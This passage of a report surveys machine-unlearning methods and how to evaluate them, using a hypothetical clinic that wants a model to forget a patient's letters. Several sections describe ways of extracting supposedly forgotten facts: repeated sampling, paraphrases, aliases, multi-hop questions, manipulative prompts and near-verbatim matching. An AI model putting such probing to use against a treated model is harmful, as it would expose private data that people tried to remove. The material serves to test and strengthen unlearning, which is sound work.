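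SimNPO's result is hard to reconcile with its perfect utility score in Dorna and colleagues' comparison. The two comparisons differ in model, data and tuning, and Dorna and colleagues' utility score covers questions about authors and world facts plus fluency on forget-set topics, but not general instructions. In a second experiment in *Unlearning That Lasts*, on facts about famous people and using Phi-3 Mini, SimNPO's win rate was 0.47. A method's effect on utility evidently varies greatly between settings, so the clinic cannot determine it from a published table. JensUn's lead also comes from the paper that introduced both the method and this set of tests.

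Refusals can spread to questions that the model should answer. The JensUn paper reports that, of 4,000 replies to related questions outside the forget set, 4.2% contained a refusal or broken text. At the clinic, a model might similarly start refusing to write letters for other patients on lithium.

Fine-tuning itself can also lower general ability. Fan and colleagues found that the models TOFU and MUSE use as starting points had already dropped substantially on IFEval, the test of following instructions, before any forgetting. If the clinic compares its treated model only with the original base model, it may attribute damage from the fine-tuning to the forgetting. The clinic also needs to compare the treated model with the fine-tuned model from before the removal.

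### Questions that mix the two sets

Tests usually keep the forget and retain sets separate, but a real request can mix the two kinds of text. For example, a letter about Feld's brother may name her as next of kin. The clinic wants the model to write that letter properly without adding anything about Feld, and testing on each set separately can't show whether it does.

Hu and colleagues built BLUR, a benchmark of such mixed cases. The simplest version puts two questions into one prompt, for example what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised (which the model should have forgotten) and the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, from a different series of novels (which it should still know). They took the original model's answer to the retain question alone as the reference and measured how much of it the treated model reproduced, using ROUGE-L recall. These are the results for NPO with a penalty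 for changed predictions:

| Forget set | Retain question alone | Both questions together |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Hazardous biology and chemistry | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Famous people | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| TOFU authors | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The scores fall sharply, but part of the fall may have nothing to do with forgetting. Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the combined prompts, and a model that answers two questions will naturally phrase the second answer differently. In their own example, the untreated model began with prime numbers and remainders when asked only about Euler's theorem in number theory. When a question about norovirus came first, it began its account of the theorem in quite different words, which would also have lowered its ROUGE-L score.

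The treated model's replies in that example are better evidence of real damage. Asked only about Euler's theorem, it gave a garbled but recognisable answer. When the norovirus question came first, it produced strings of symbols and nothing about the theorem. This is a single case, but the untreated model handled it.

Another test, by Hu and colleagues, has a proper control. They replaced a wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forget set, which leaves the right answer unchanged. For a model that had undergone RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The other five methods lost less than one point or gained slightly. This is consistent with how RMU works, since if a forget-set term sends the activations in a random direction, the model handles the rest of the prompt worse too. Similarly, an RMU-treated clinic model might fail on the brother's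 letter once Feld's name appears, but pass every test that doesn't mention her name.

Some questions cannot be split into two parts. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 that compare *Harry Potter* with *The Lord of the Rings*, and had a language model grade the replies of models that should have forgotten only *Harry Potter*. In more than 80% of cases, the grade for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings* was below 3 out of 5. One model, asked how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power, just repeated the question. But it is unclear how a model that is supposed to know only half of the comparison should answer, and again there are no grades for the original model.

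### Fitting the method to the test

A benchmark with fixed questions also lets developers tune a method until it passes those questions and little else. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that forgetting benchmarks encourage this. Some don't separately define what the model should forget, so developers have to work it out from the test questions. Others have no held-out questions, so anyone who designs a filter for prompts about the forget set ends up inspecting the test questions. The problem is worse because a few benchmarks are so influential. Of 72 papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed, 82% evaluated forgetting with a forget set and a retain set, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

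Dorna and colleagues reply that tuning on the test data is legitimate when the aim is forgetting. Developers normally must not do this, because the model has to work on new data. Here the aim is to erase a known set of texts, so they can check those texts and adjust the method until they are gone. This is a good answer as far as the texts are concerned. The clinic knows exactly which letters are about Feld, and it should keep going until the model no longer reproduces them.

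The reply does not apply to the questions, since the clinic cannot know how somebody will ask about her. Dorna and colleagues partly concede this by testing with paraphrases, because TOFU otherwise reuses its training questions. The reply also does not apply to the retain set, because there the model has to work on new data. Training and scoring the model on the same retained letters will make the score too high. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* avoids this by holding 400 retained questions out of the forgetting process for evaluation.

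In the comparison of eight methods, Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires the retain-only model, which a developer would not normally have. That rule favours settings that forget too much. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO scored well on memorisation and utility but only 0.06 on privacy. Settings closer to the retain-only level might have given them better privacy scores, so their low rank may be partly due to the tuning rule. Dorna and colleagues leave open whether developers should use different measures for tuning and for the final ranking. The clinic can do so with little extra work, by tuning on Feld's letters and some of the retained ones, and keeping the membership tests, the mixed prompts and a separate set of retained letters for a single check at the end.

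## Does forgetting only the sensitive words preserve more of the rest?

Most of Marta Feld's letter consists of phrases the model also needs for other letters, so the clinic could try to make it forget only the words that reveal something about her. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) found that most tokens in the answers a model is supposed to forget in TOFU are common words. A few of these answers contain nothing sensitive, because they only state that no information is available.

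Token-selective methods give each token a weight w:

forget loss = Σ wₜ × log p(xₜ | text before it)

Minimising this sum during training lowers the probability of tokens with a high weight and doesn't directly affect tokens with a weight of zero. If every weight is 1, this is plain gradient ascent. The methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

### Marking the sensitive spans

An early method, SEUL, sets the weight to 1 inside marked spans and 0 elsewhere. *Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to mark the spans. The first, which takes little compute, marks every token whose log-probability before treatment is below a threshold, such as the passage's average. The second uses ChatGPT to mark private details and then to rate each marked span without the surrounding text, and drops the spans with the lowest rating.

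The researchers compared both with the marks that two people made on 50 passages:

| Marked by | Share of text marked | Human-marked spans covered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.1% | – |
| Software that finds names and other entities | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Low-probability rule | 13.7% | 72.0% |
| ChatGPT | 9.5% | 75.1% |

Even ChatGPT missed a quarter of what people considered sensitive. If the clinic used an outside service to mark Feld's letters, it would also disclose them again.

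The low-probability rule has a more basic weakness, because the model can easily predict a secret it has memorised. If the model gives every digit of Feld's number a probability of 0.98, the rule will probably skip the number and mark unusual turns of phrase instead. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write code, raises a related objection. Programmers give variables unique names that are hard to predict, while secret keys often follow predictable patterns, so the rule would remove the names and leave the keys.

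### Scoring only the marked tokens

Ordinary scores average over the whole passage, so Wang and colleagues also proposed versions that cover only the marked tokens. Sensitive memorisation accuracy (S-MA) is token accuracy restricted to them:

S-MA = marked tokens that are the model's top choice / all marked tokens

Sensitive extraction likelihood (S-EL) follows the formula for extraction likelihood, but its overlap counts only those n-grams in the output that contain marked tokens. (The published formula for this overlap contains a condition that is always true, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

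Take the sentence "You can reach Ms Feld by phone on 5550147 at any time before noon today." With one token per digit and one for the full stop, it has 22 tokens. The model predicts 21 of them, of which seven are marked digits and 14 are ordinary. Compare two treated models:

- Model A still predicts all seven digits but only five of the ordinary tokens. After "on" it writes "5550147 if you need any more help."
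- Model B predicts none of the digits and 12 of the ordinary tokens. After "on" it writes "3629832 at any time before noon today."

We can measure the overlap using runs of three tokens and a single starting point, just before the number. Each output has 12 such runs, five of which occur in the true text. In model A's output, seven runs contain marked digits, and five of those seven match the true text.

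| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 12/21 = 0.57 | 12/21 = 0.57 |
| S-MA | 7/7 = 1 | 0/7 = 0 |
| Overlap, whole text | 5/12 = 0.42 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Overlap, marked tokens only | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0 |

The sensitive scores differ between a model that leaks the number and one that doesn't, even though the whole-sequence scores are identical. But with the ten-token runs that Wang and colleagues use, S-EL, like extraction likelihood, can still miss a number that the model puts into a new sentence.

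S-EL also depends on where the secret appears in the text. Starting points after the number have no marked tokens left to count. If they contribute 0 and runs are three tokens long, even a model that recites the sentence perfectly scores only 15/19, or 0.79. The score would be much lower if the same number appeared near the start of a 200-token letter.

### How much the marks save

Wang and colleagues compared SEUL with Jang and colleagues' method, gradient ascent on whole passages. They trained each model to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each. They used the low-probability rule to choose which words to forget in training, but calculated the sensitive scores on the words ChatGPT had marked.

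| Model | Treatment | S-EL (%) | S-MA (%) | Accuracy, 8 benchmarks (%) | Dialogue perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | None | 22.0 | 62.4 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| | All tokens | 1.3 | 22.9 | 40.9 | 539.1 |
| | Marked tokens | 0.3 | 16.1 | 41.0 | 179.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 19.9 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 9.0 |
| | All tokens | 1.5 | 22.3 | 52.1 | 21.0 |
| | Marked tokens | 1.2 | 12.3 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
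| Mistral 7B | None | 19.0 | 63.9 | 62.5 | 9.1 |
| | All tokens | 2.1 | 23.6 | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| | Marked tokens | 1.3 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 17.0 |

Restricting forgetting to the sensitive words prevented only about a third of Llama's loss of accuracy and a quarter of Mistral's. Marking those words better also helped. When ChatGPT marked the spans, the smallest model's perplexity rose to 102.4 instead of 179.8.

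Forgetting only the sensitive words helped most clearly when a forget request also contained general knowledge. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every passage in the forget set. GPT-Neo 1.3B could still complete that sentence after SEUL, but not after gradient ascent on all tokens. Feld's letter might similarly include standard advice on taking lithium, which the clinic would want the model to keep.

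### Choosing tokens by comparing models

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, choose the tokens with two assistant models, for instance one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set. They select a token if

|p₁(token | text before it) − p₂(token | text before it)| > γ

and extend the loss to the two tokens on either side, so that the whole phrase goes. They apply gradient ascent to the selected tokens and ordinary training to the retain set. The fair baseline is therefore GradDiff, which does the same with all tokens. On MUSE's news articles, both brought verbatim and knowledge memorisation down to 0.03 or less. Knowledge of the retain set fell from 0.55 to 0.17 with GradDiff, and to 0.19 or 0.20 with selection, so nearly all the damage remained. On TOFU, selection gave better truth scores for the retained authors (0.44 or 0.48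 against 0.39) but lower ones for real-world facts.

The comparison resembles the one behind TRAP, but happens after training. If both assistants are large language models, the second is close to a retain-only model, which the clinic could release instead. Wan and colleagues also tried n-gram models, which count short word sequences and need only about 20 megabytes of memory. These worked about as well in their tests and make more sense for a clinic that wants to avoid retraining.

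Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, need no second model. They weight each token by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many alternatives:

wₜ = n × Hₜ / (H₁ + … + Hₙ)

Here n is the length of the answer and Hₜ is the entropy at position t. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, the entropy weights raised forget quality from 0.002 with equal weights to 0.32, and slightly reduced the loss of utility, from 4.3% to 3.5%. For Llama 2 7B, averaged over the three sizes of forget set, the entropy weights improved forgetting but reduced utility more (by 2.3%) than equal weights did (1.6%).

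The same experiments show that forgetting can fail if it targets too few words. When Koh and colleagues restricted forgetting to named entities, forget quality on the 1B model was about 0.00000001, far worse than with all tokens. The target probability for the chosen words is that of the retrained model, not zero. The retrained model gave the important answer words an average probability of 0.415, compared with 0.957 before forgetting. Entropy weighting also ended at 0.415. NPO passed the forget-quality test but left these words at 0.568, so passing the test does not establish that the model has lost them.

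### Learned weights, and why the loss matters too

*Learning What to Forget* starts from the idea that a token is safe to forget if lowering its probability does not damage performance on the retain set. Feld's phone number passes this test, while "sincerely" fails it because other letters need the word. Checking every token separately would take far too much training, so the method, ATWU, learns the weights while it changes the model. A linear function of the model's internal activations gives each token a weight g between 0 and 1, and the token's forget loss is

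g × p^(βg) × log p

The total loss also includes an ordinary retain loss and two terms for the token weights. One term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, and the other keeps the average weight near a chosen share of the tokens. Training alternates between updating the token weights and updating the model.

The factor p^(βg) keeps the method from lowering the probability p too far. For g = 1 and β = 1, the loss is lowest at p = 0.37, so training raises the probability if it falls below that value.

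The paper compares several methods on Llama 3.2 1B, again trained to forget 10% of TOFU's authors. A language model scored the replies to several wordings of each question. "Forgetting" is the percentage fall in the score of the most revealing reply, and "damage" is the percentage fall in the average score on retained questions. "Saturated" means the forget loss includes a factor like p^β.

| How the method weights tokens | Forget loss | Forgetting | Damage | Difference |
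|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-probability rule (SEUL) | Ordinary | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| Two large language models | Ordinary | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Two n-gram models | Ordinary | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| Entropy | Ordinary | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Reference labels | Ordinary | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| All tokens equally | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Reference labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
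| Learned weights (ATWU) | Saturated | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

The reference labels mark the words that carry the answer. With the ordinary loss, even these labels did no better than the saturated loss applied to every token. Using the labels with the saturated loss more than doubled the result. Good labels are therefore valuable, but only with a loss that saturates.

A well-tuned method can also do well without selecting tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU reached a difference of 85.9, compared with 91.7 for ATWU and 62.1 for the saturated loss on all tokens. RMU also did less damage to the retained answers than ATWU (1.3% against 3.5%). On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, ATWU's lead over the saturated loss was smaller (58.7 against 51.9), and ATWU still lost 22.7% of the retained score. These results are from single runs.

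*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) offers broader but less detailed support. It identifies important tokens by masking parts of the text and reports that token-level versions of four methods beat the originals on three models. The largest gains were 32.6% in forgetting and 19.0% in utility.

### What happens to the unmarked words

A weight of zero does not protect a word, because all the words depend on the same weights in the model. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words in TOFU and applied NPO only to those. Model utility still fell by 74%, and the loss on the unmarked words rose although nothing in the training targeted them. Their remedy, TPO, adds ordinary training on the unmarked words:

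loss = −(2/β) × log σ(β × (z₀ − z)) − log p(unmarked words)

Here z is the average logit of the marked words, z₀ is its value before treatment, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. NPO can also make a word less probable by raising the scores of unrelated words, and lowering the logit directly avoids this side effect.

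On MUSE's *Harry Potter* books, where a smaller masked language model marked the sensitive words, TPO had a utility score of 40.2 after forgetting, compared with 10.6 for NPO and 69.4 for the original model. Both methods also trained on the retain set, and both nearly eliminated verbatim copying. On the news articles, TPO's utility was only slightly higher than NPO's (43.7 against 42.4), and its verbatim copying score was 29.4, above the 19.8 of the model trained only on the retain set.

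Chu and colleagues use a similar approach, CodeEraser, for passwords, email addresses and keys in program code:

loss = Σ log p(secret tokens) − γ × Σ log p(surrounding code) + λ × divergence term

The divergence term moves predictions for the secrets away from the original model's and keeps predictions for a retain set close to them. In each run, a model had to forget 32 samples:

| Model | Treatment | Token accuracy on secrets (%) | Coding tasks solved at first attempt (%) |
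|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 96.3 | 61.1 |
| | All tokens | 24.2 | 40.7 |
| | CodeEraser | 8.5 | 61.7 |
| CodeGen 2B | None | 99.9 | 24.7 |
| | All tokens | 18.0 | 21.2 |
| | CodeEraser | 31.7 | 23.0 |

This is the strongest evidence that forgetting only the sensitive words can preserve utility, perhaps because a key is largely unrelated to the code around it. In a separate test on CodeParrot, coding performance declined noticeably once the forget set reached 256 samples.

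The forgetting scores are less convincing. Like Jang and colleagues, Chu and colleagues use the average for unseen text as the threshold for forgetting. For the smaller CodeGen model, the accuracy threshold was 48.8%, so a final accuracy of 45.1% passed. That threshold is lenient for a random key, which a model should hardly be able to guess. The same pattern-matching software chose the secrets for both training and scoring, so if it misses a password, CodeEraser won't remove it and the test won't detect it.

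Training on the unmarked words may also strengthen the model's memory of them, which is a problem for a novel or the rest of Feld's letter, though hardly for public code around a key. Her letter might also mention regular blood tests for drug levels, kidney function and thyroid function. If the clinic marks only "lithium", a competent medical model could infer the drug from those tests. The clinic could check this by blanking out the marked words and comparing how often the treated and retain-only models fill them in correctly.

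Scores based on the original wording can miss such leaks. In *Learning What to Forget*, FUNDIAL, a variant of UNDIAL that targets nouns, reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.71 to 0.05, close to ATWU's 0.04. But the judge's forgetting score was only 40.9 for FUNDIAL, compared with 84.4 for ATWU. S-MA can miss leaks in the same way, so the clinic should have someone mark the letters independently for scoring, and should also ask the model about the facts in them.

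### Obliviate: breaking up the copy

A publisher may only want to stop a model from reproducing its text word for word. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) want a model to stop reciting *Harry Potter* but still be able to discuss it, so they choose which tokens to change by position instead of meaning. With a stride of 5, the method changes one token, skips five and changes the next.

At each chosen position, it takes the model's ten most probable tokens, removes the true one and rescales the rest. If the model gives "pointing" 0.9, "staring" 0.05, "looking" 0.03 and "waving" 0.02, the new target is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the last three. The total loss is

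loss = λ_f × KL(new target, model) + λ_m × KL(original model, model)

where KL measures the difference between two distributions. The first term applies at the chosen positions and the second at all others. Unlike ordinary training on those other tokens, the second term does not encourage the model to memorise them further.

Russinovich and Salem first trained four models to recite ten invented articles of about 380 words each. After treatment, the longest match with the original fell from more than 360 words to four or five. They call this score the longest common subsequence, but it presumably counts only unbroken runs, since any two long English paragraphs share more than five words in order if gaps are allowed. A limit of about five words is roughly what the stride, the spacing between changed tokens, would produce. With a stride of 50, which changes only about 2% of the tokens, the longest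 match was still 68 tokens.

Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks mostly changed by no more than one percentage point, though Qwen 2.5 7B lost about two points on one. A stride of 0, the closest setting to an all-token baseline, lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7%, and the model began to repeat words. Changing every other token did little harm, but utility dropped sharply with a stride of 5 and no second term. Holding the other tokens in place evidently matters more than changing very few tokens.

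Forgetting only the sensitive words could break up a verbatim copy but still leave a close paraphrase. In the paper's sample continuation from *Harry Potter*, the treated model still writes "Privet Drive, were proud to say that", but then adds a son named Donald and an old bicycle. The first few changes sent the story in a different direction. This is only one example. The paper's scores all measure shared words, so they could miss a paraphrase that replaces most of them. Counting near-verbatim matches would at least catch copies with small edits.

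Obliviate would do little to protect Feld's patient number. It skips any token the model gives a probability of 100%, so it might leave a firmly memorised number untouched. If it didn't skip the number, a stride of 5 would change only one or two of the eight digits, giving about as little protection as goldfish loss. Russinovich and Salem acknowledge that a determined user could still extract information with a series of yes-or-no questions.

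## What does a test miss when it asks once, in one wording?

Suppose the clinic has treated its model and asks it, with greedy decoding, which medicine Marta Feld takes. The model outputs "I don't know." A user might still get the answer, because most services sample their replies and because people repeat and reword their questions. A test that relies on one greedy answer to one question therefore tends to overstate how much the model has forgotten. A more thorough test can understate it, because a model given enough attempts will sometimes produce, by chance, a fact it never learned.

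### Repeating the question

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, worked out what a tester can conclude from repeated sampling. The tester puts one question to the model n times and marks each answer as a leak or not. If c answers leak, then with confidence 1 − α the chance that the next answer leaks is no higher than

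bound = the (1 − α) quantile of the beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c

If none of n answers leaks, the upper bound on the chance that any one answer leaks is 1 − α^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the bound is 3.0% after 100 answers without a leak and 0.3% after 1,000.

Some scores, such as ROUGE-L, measure leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. For these, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer scores above a chosen level x:

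bound(x) = share of sampled answers that score above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

They drew 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question. The added term for that many answers is 0.038 at 95% confidence, so this version could never show that the leak rate was below 3.8%. The yes-or-no version could lower that limit to 0.3% with the same answers, so it is the better choice for something like Feld's patient number.

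Scholten and colleagues tried the yes-or-no test on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had treated to make it forget *Harry Potter*. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The greedy answers suggested that the model had forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound was above 10%. A bound above 10% doesn't mean that the model leaked that often, because at 95% confidence a tester who drew 28 answers or fewer would get such a bound even if none of them leaked.

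Reisizadeh and colleagues look at what a persistent user could obtain. Their score, leak@k, is the expected leakage of the worst of k answers to the same question:

leak@k = expected value of max(s₁, …, s_k)

A tester could draw k answers and take the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n = 200 answers and average the highest score over every possible selection of k of them. They don't have to list the selections. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and s₀ = 0,

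leak@k ≈ Σ (s_j − s_j₋₁) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)], summed over j = 1, …, n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For yes-or-no scores with c leaks, this becomes 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of selections that contain at least one leak. If two of 200 answers about Feld name her medicine, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is 0.87. The estimate is correct on average but rough for a single question. If the true leak rate were exactly 1%, 128 new answers would include a leak only 72% of the time.

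The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and the 20 TOFU authors it was supposed to forget. A classifier judged whether each answer implied the true one. These are the results with unrestricted sampling:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
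| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The entropy penalty, Scholten and colleagues' own remedy, makes the model more certain of its answers on the forget set, so that sampling seldom departs from the greedy answer. This prevents leaks only if the greedy answer is wrong. Here, NPO with the penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone.

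If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 20.6%, nearly all would leak at least once in 128 answers. About a quarter never did, so the leaks must be concentrated in some of the questions. The clinic should therefore look at the results for each fact about Feld as well as the average.

### Lucky guesses

The retain-only model's row in the table is the most important, because that model was never trained on the data, yet its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622. *Unlearning That Lasts* points out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that guesses at random on such a question will almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts. The classifier may also accept some wrong answers.

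An example from the news articles in MUSE shows how easily this happens. The question is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. With greedy decoding, the retain-only model produced a string of codes, but one of 64 sampled answers gave 669. This was presumably a guess, since the new number is so close to the old one.

The natural target for leak@k is therefore the retain-only model's score at the same k. Before forgetting, the model scored 0.119 above that target with one answer and 0.264 above it with 128. NPO removed 69% of the excess with one answer and 53% with 128. So repeated sampling reveals knowledge that a single answer misses, but much less than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the retain-only model at every k in the table.

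RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, scores much further below the retain-only model, at 0.041 compared with 0.622. After an initial round of forgetting, it repeatedly samples answers from the current model, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and trains on the enlarged set. Such a low score suits a secret that nobody could guess, and RULE also had the best score on the retained authors. But the low score also means that the treated model avoids right answers it should sometimes hit by chance. As with other methods that forget too much, this could show an attacker which authors somebody had tried to remove. RULE is also evaluated with the same kind of score it uses to select training answers, which may make the result look better than it is. On the news articles, its leakage score was still 0.68 at k = 128, compared with 0.94 for NPO. Its score on retained questions there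 was 0.20, compared with 0.30 for NPO and 0.32 before forgetting.

The clinic's target should depend on the fact being tested. The chance of guessing an eight-digit number in 128 attempts is about one in 780,000, so any correct answer is strong evidence of a leak. The medicine is easier to guess, and a retain-only model that picks drugs at random will sometimes produce lithium. A user who gets a dozen different drugs across 128 replies, including lithium, has also learned little, even though leak@128 is 1. How often the right drug appears is more informative. If lithium appears in 40 of 128 replies from the treated model and five of 128 from the retain-only model, the treated model still holds information about Feld.

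Results also depend on the sampling settings. In top-p sampling, the model draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set p to 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose as they sampled more answers, even at a temperature of 1. With p that low, the model often has only one token to choose from, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. With p = 1, leakage rose with the number of answers even at a temperature of 0.2. A company can therefore reduce leaks by lowering p on its own service, but anyone who has the model file can raise it. A test should use the most permissive settings that a user could choose.

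### Copies with small changes

Repeated sampling still misses leaks if the test accepts only an exact copy. Sequence probability, for instance, accounts for every possible attempt but counts only one wording. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, the passage that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". When Llama 1 13B is given the start of the passage, its most probable continuation matches the book except for an ellipsis in place of the final full stop, so greedy exact match records no extraction.

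The usual way to allow for such differences is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The chance that the model produces a nearly exact copy is then

near-verbatim probability = sum of the probabilities of all continuations within e edits of the true suffix

When e = 0, this is the ordinary sequence probability. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.143, the version with the ellipsis has 0.148, and a version with two edits has 0.067. These three alone add up to 0.358.

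Nobody can add up all the versions. For a suffix of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens. Sampling is also expensive. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the technical paper behind the *Gatsby* example, puts the cost of a reliable estimate at about 100,000 samples per passage when the true probability is 0.1%. The paper's cheaper method works as follows:

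1. Start from the prefix and keep up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. Extend each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens, and compute the exact probability of every result under top-k sampling.
3. Keep the 20 most probable and repeat until the last token.
4. At the last token, keep all the results, up to 800 of them.
5. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

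The sum can't exceed the true total, because each probability in it is exact and the search can only leave versions out. The search takes about as much compute as 20 samples. It works because a memorised passage leaves the model few likely choices. A token that isn't the model's top choice has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.1%, so a continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the top choice at most nine times. The search is likely to keep such continuations. For the *Gatsby* passage, it found a total of 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

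The researchers applied the method to OLMo 2 32B and passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. This is the share of passages that counted as extracted:

| | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing for both sampling and small changes raised the rate about fourfold. The rates stayed near zero for articles written after the model's training, so chance matches alone do not explain the increase.

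Across the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 passages counted as extracted from Llama 2 70B, and the exact test would have missed 1,606 of them. For 1,289 of those, the exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, and the version with the space had a probability of 0.777. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned the book from several editions. A publisher that tests a model with its own edition could therefore miss memorised text because the typography differs.

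The gap also grows with model size. The exact test missed 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with the 1,606 for the 70-billion version. Results from a small model are therefore a poor guide to how much exact matching will miss in a large one.

These experiments used ordinary pretrained models, but the lesson applies even more to treated models. A method that made the model change one comma in every 50 tokens would pass an exact test on most passages and leave the text readable. But the tolerance has to fit the target. If Feld's patient number is in the suffix, a limit of five edits would count a copy as a match even with five of the number's eight digits wrong. The clinic should allow edits in the sentences but require the number to be exact.

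### Asking in other words

*Unlearning That Lasts* tests each of its 100 historical facts with 15 paraphrases of a question, five written by each of three language models. The testers put each paraphrase to the treated model twice, once alone and once after three questions from the retain set with their answers. A fact counted as forgotten only if another language model judged every reply to be wrong.

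This raised the share of facts that the models still produced by up to 43 percentage points, for RMU, compared with asking the original question once. But the share also rose by 31 points for the original model, which had not undergone any unlearning. Much of the increase therefore comes from giving a model more chances to produce a fact it half knows. Guessing should matter less here than on TOFU, because the answers are names, dates and places.

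The 43-point rise came from methods that used only one wording of each question in training. The main comparison added five paraphrases that were not in the test to the training data, and RMU then produced only 12% of the facts. So a developer can fix part of this weakness by training on several wordings. Adding hints and fill-in-the-blank questions to the test made almost no difference, which suggests that testing with 15 paraphrases already reveals most of what such simple variations can reveal.

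The stricter test can also separate methods that otherwise look alike. On direct questions about famous people from the RWKU benchmark, GradDiff had a ROUGE score of 1.6 out of 100 and JensUn 1.8. By the worst-case test, GradDiff still answered 22.1% of the questions and JensUn 6.1%. (The comparison changes both the number of wordings and the way of scoring, so the paraphrases can't take all the credit.)

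The format of the question matters too. In an example from Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU both change a model's multiple-choice answer from the correct B to D, but the two resulting models behave quite differently when they have to write an answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues add that a model may choose the wrong option but reveal the right information in its explanation.

Evidence on other languages is mixed. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* concludes that forgetting works differently from one language to another and that developers need to treat several languages together. However, in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) asked treated models plain questions on TOFU in seven other languages and found a leak rate of only 2.95%. Manipulative prompts recovered information in 72.8–84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the untreated model. Those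 figures cover only two invented authors and have no retain-only model for comparison, so some of the recovered answers may be guesses.

### Reaching a fact indirectly

A user may ask about Feld without naming her. They could use an alias, such as her maiden name, or ask which medicine a certain man's sister takes. That question is "multi-hop" because the model has to work out who the sister is before it can name the medicine.

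Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions automatically. They find out what a model knows about the target before treatment, then turn this knowledge into direct questions, multi-step questions and versions with aliases. Testing the untreated model is useful because a wrong answer counts as forgetting only if the model could have given the right one before. They find that small changes of this kind can recover facts that a treated model no longer gives when asked directly.

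The researchers also looked at the model's internal activations. According to *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, a summary of the project, direct questions usually rely on a few dominant pathways, which forgetting methods disrupt. Multi-hop questions use other pathways that often remain intact. This would explain why training on more paraphrases of the direct question may not be enough. *Breaking Chains* (2024) had already tested multi-hop questions after removing single facts from Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 Mini.

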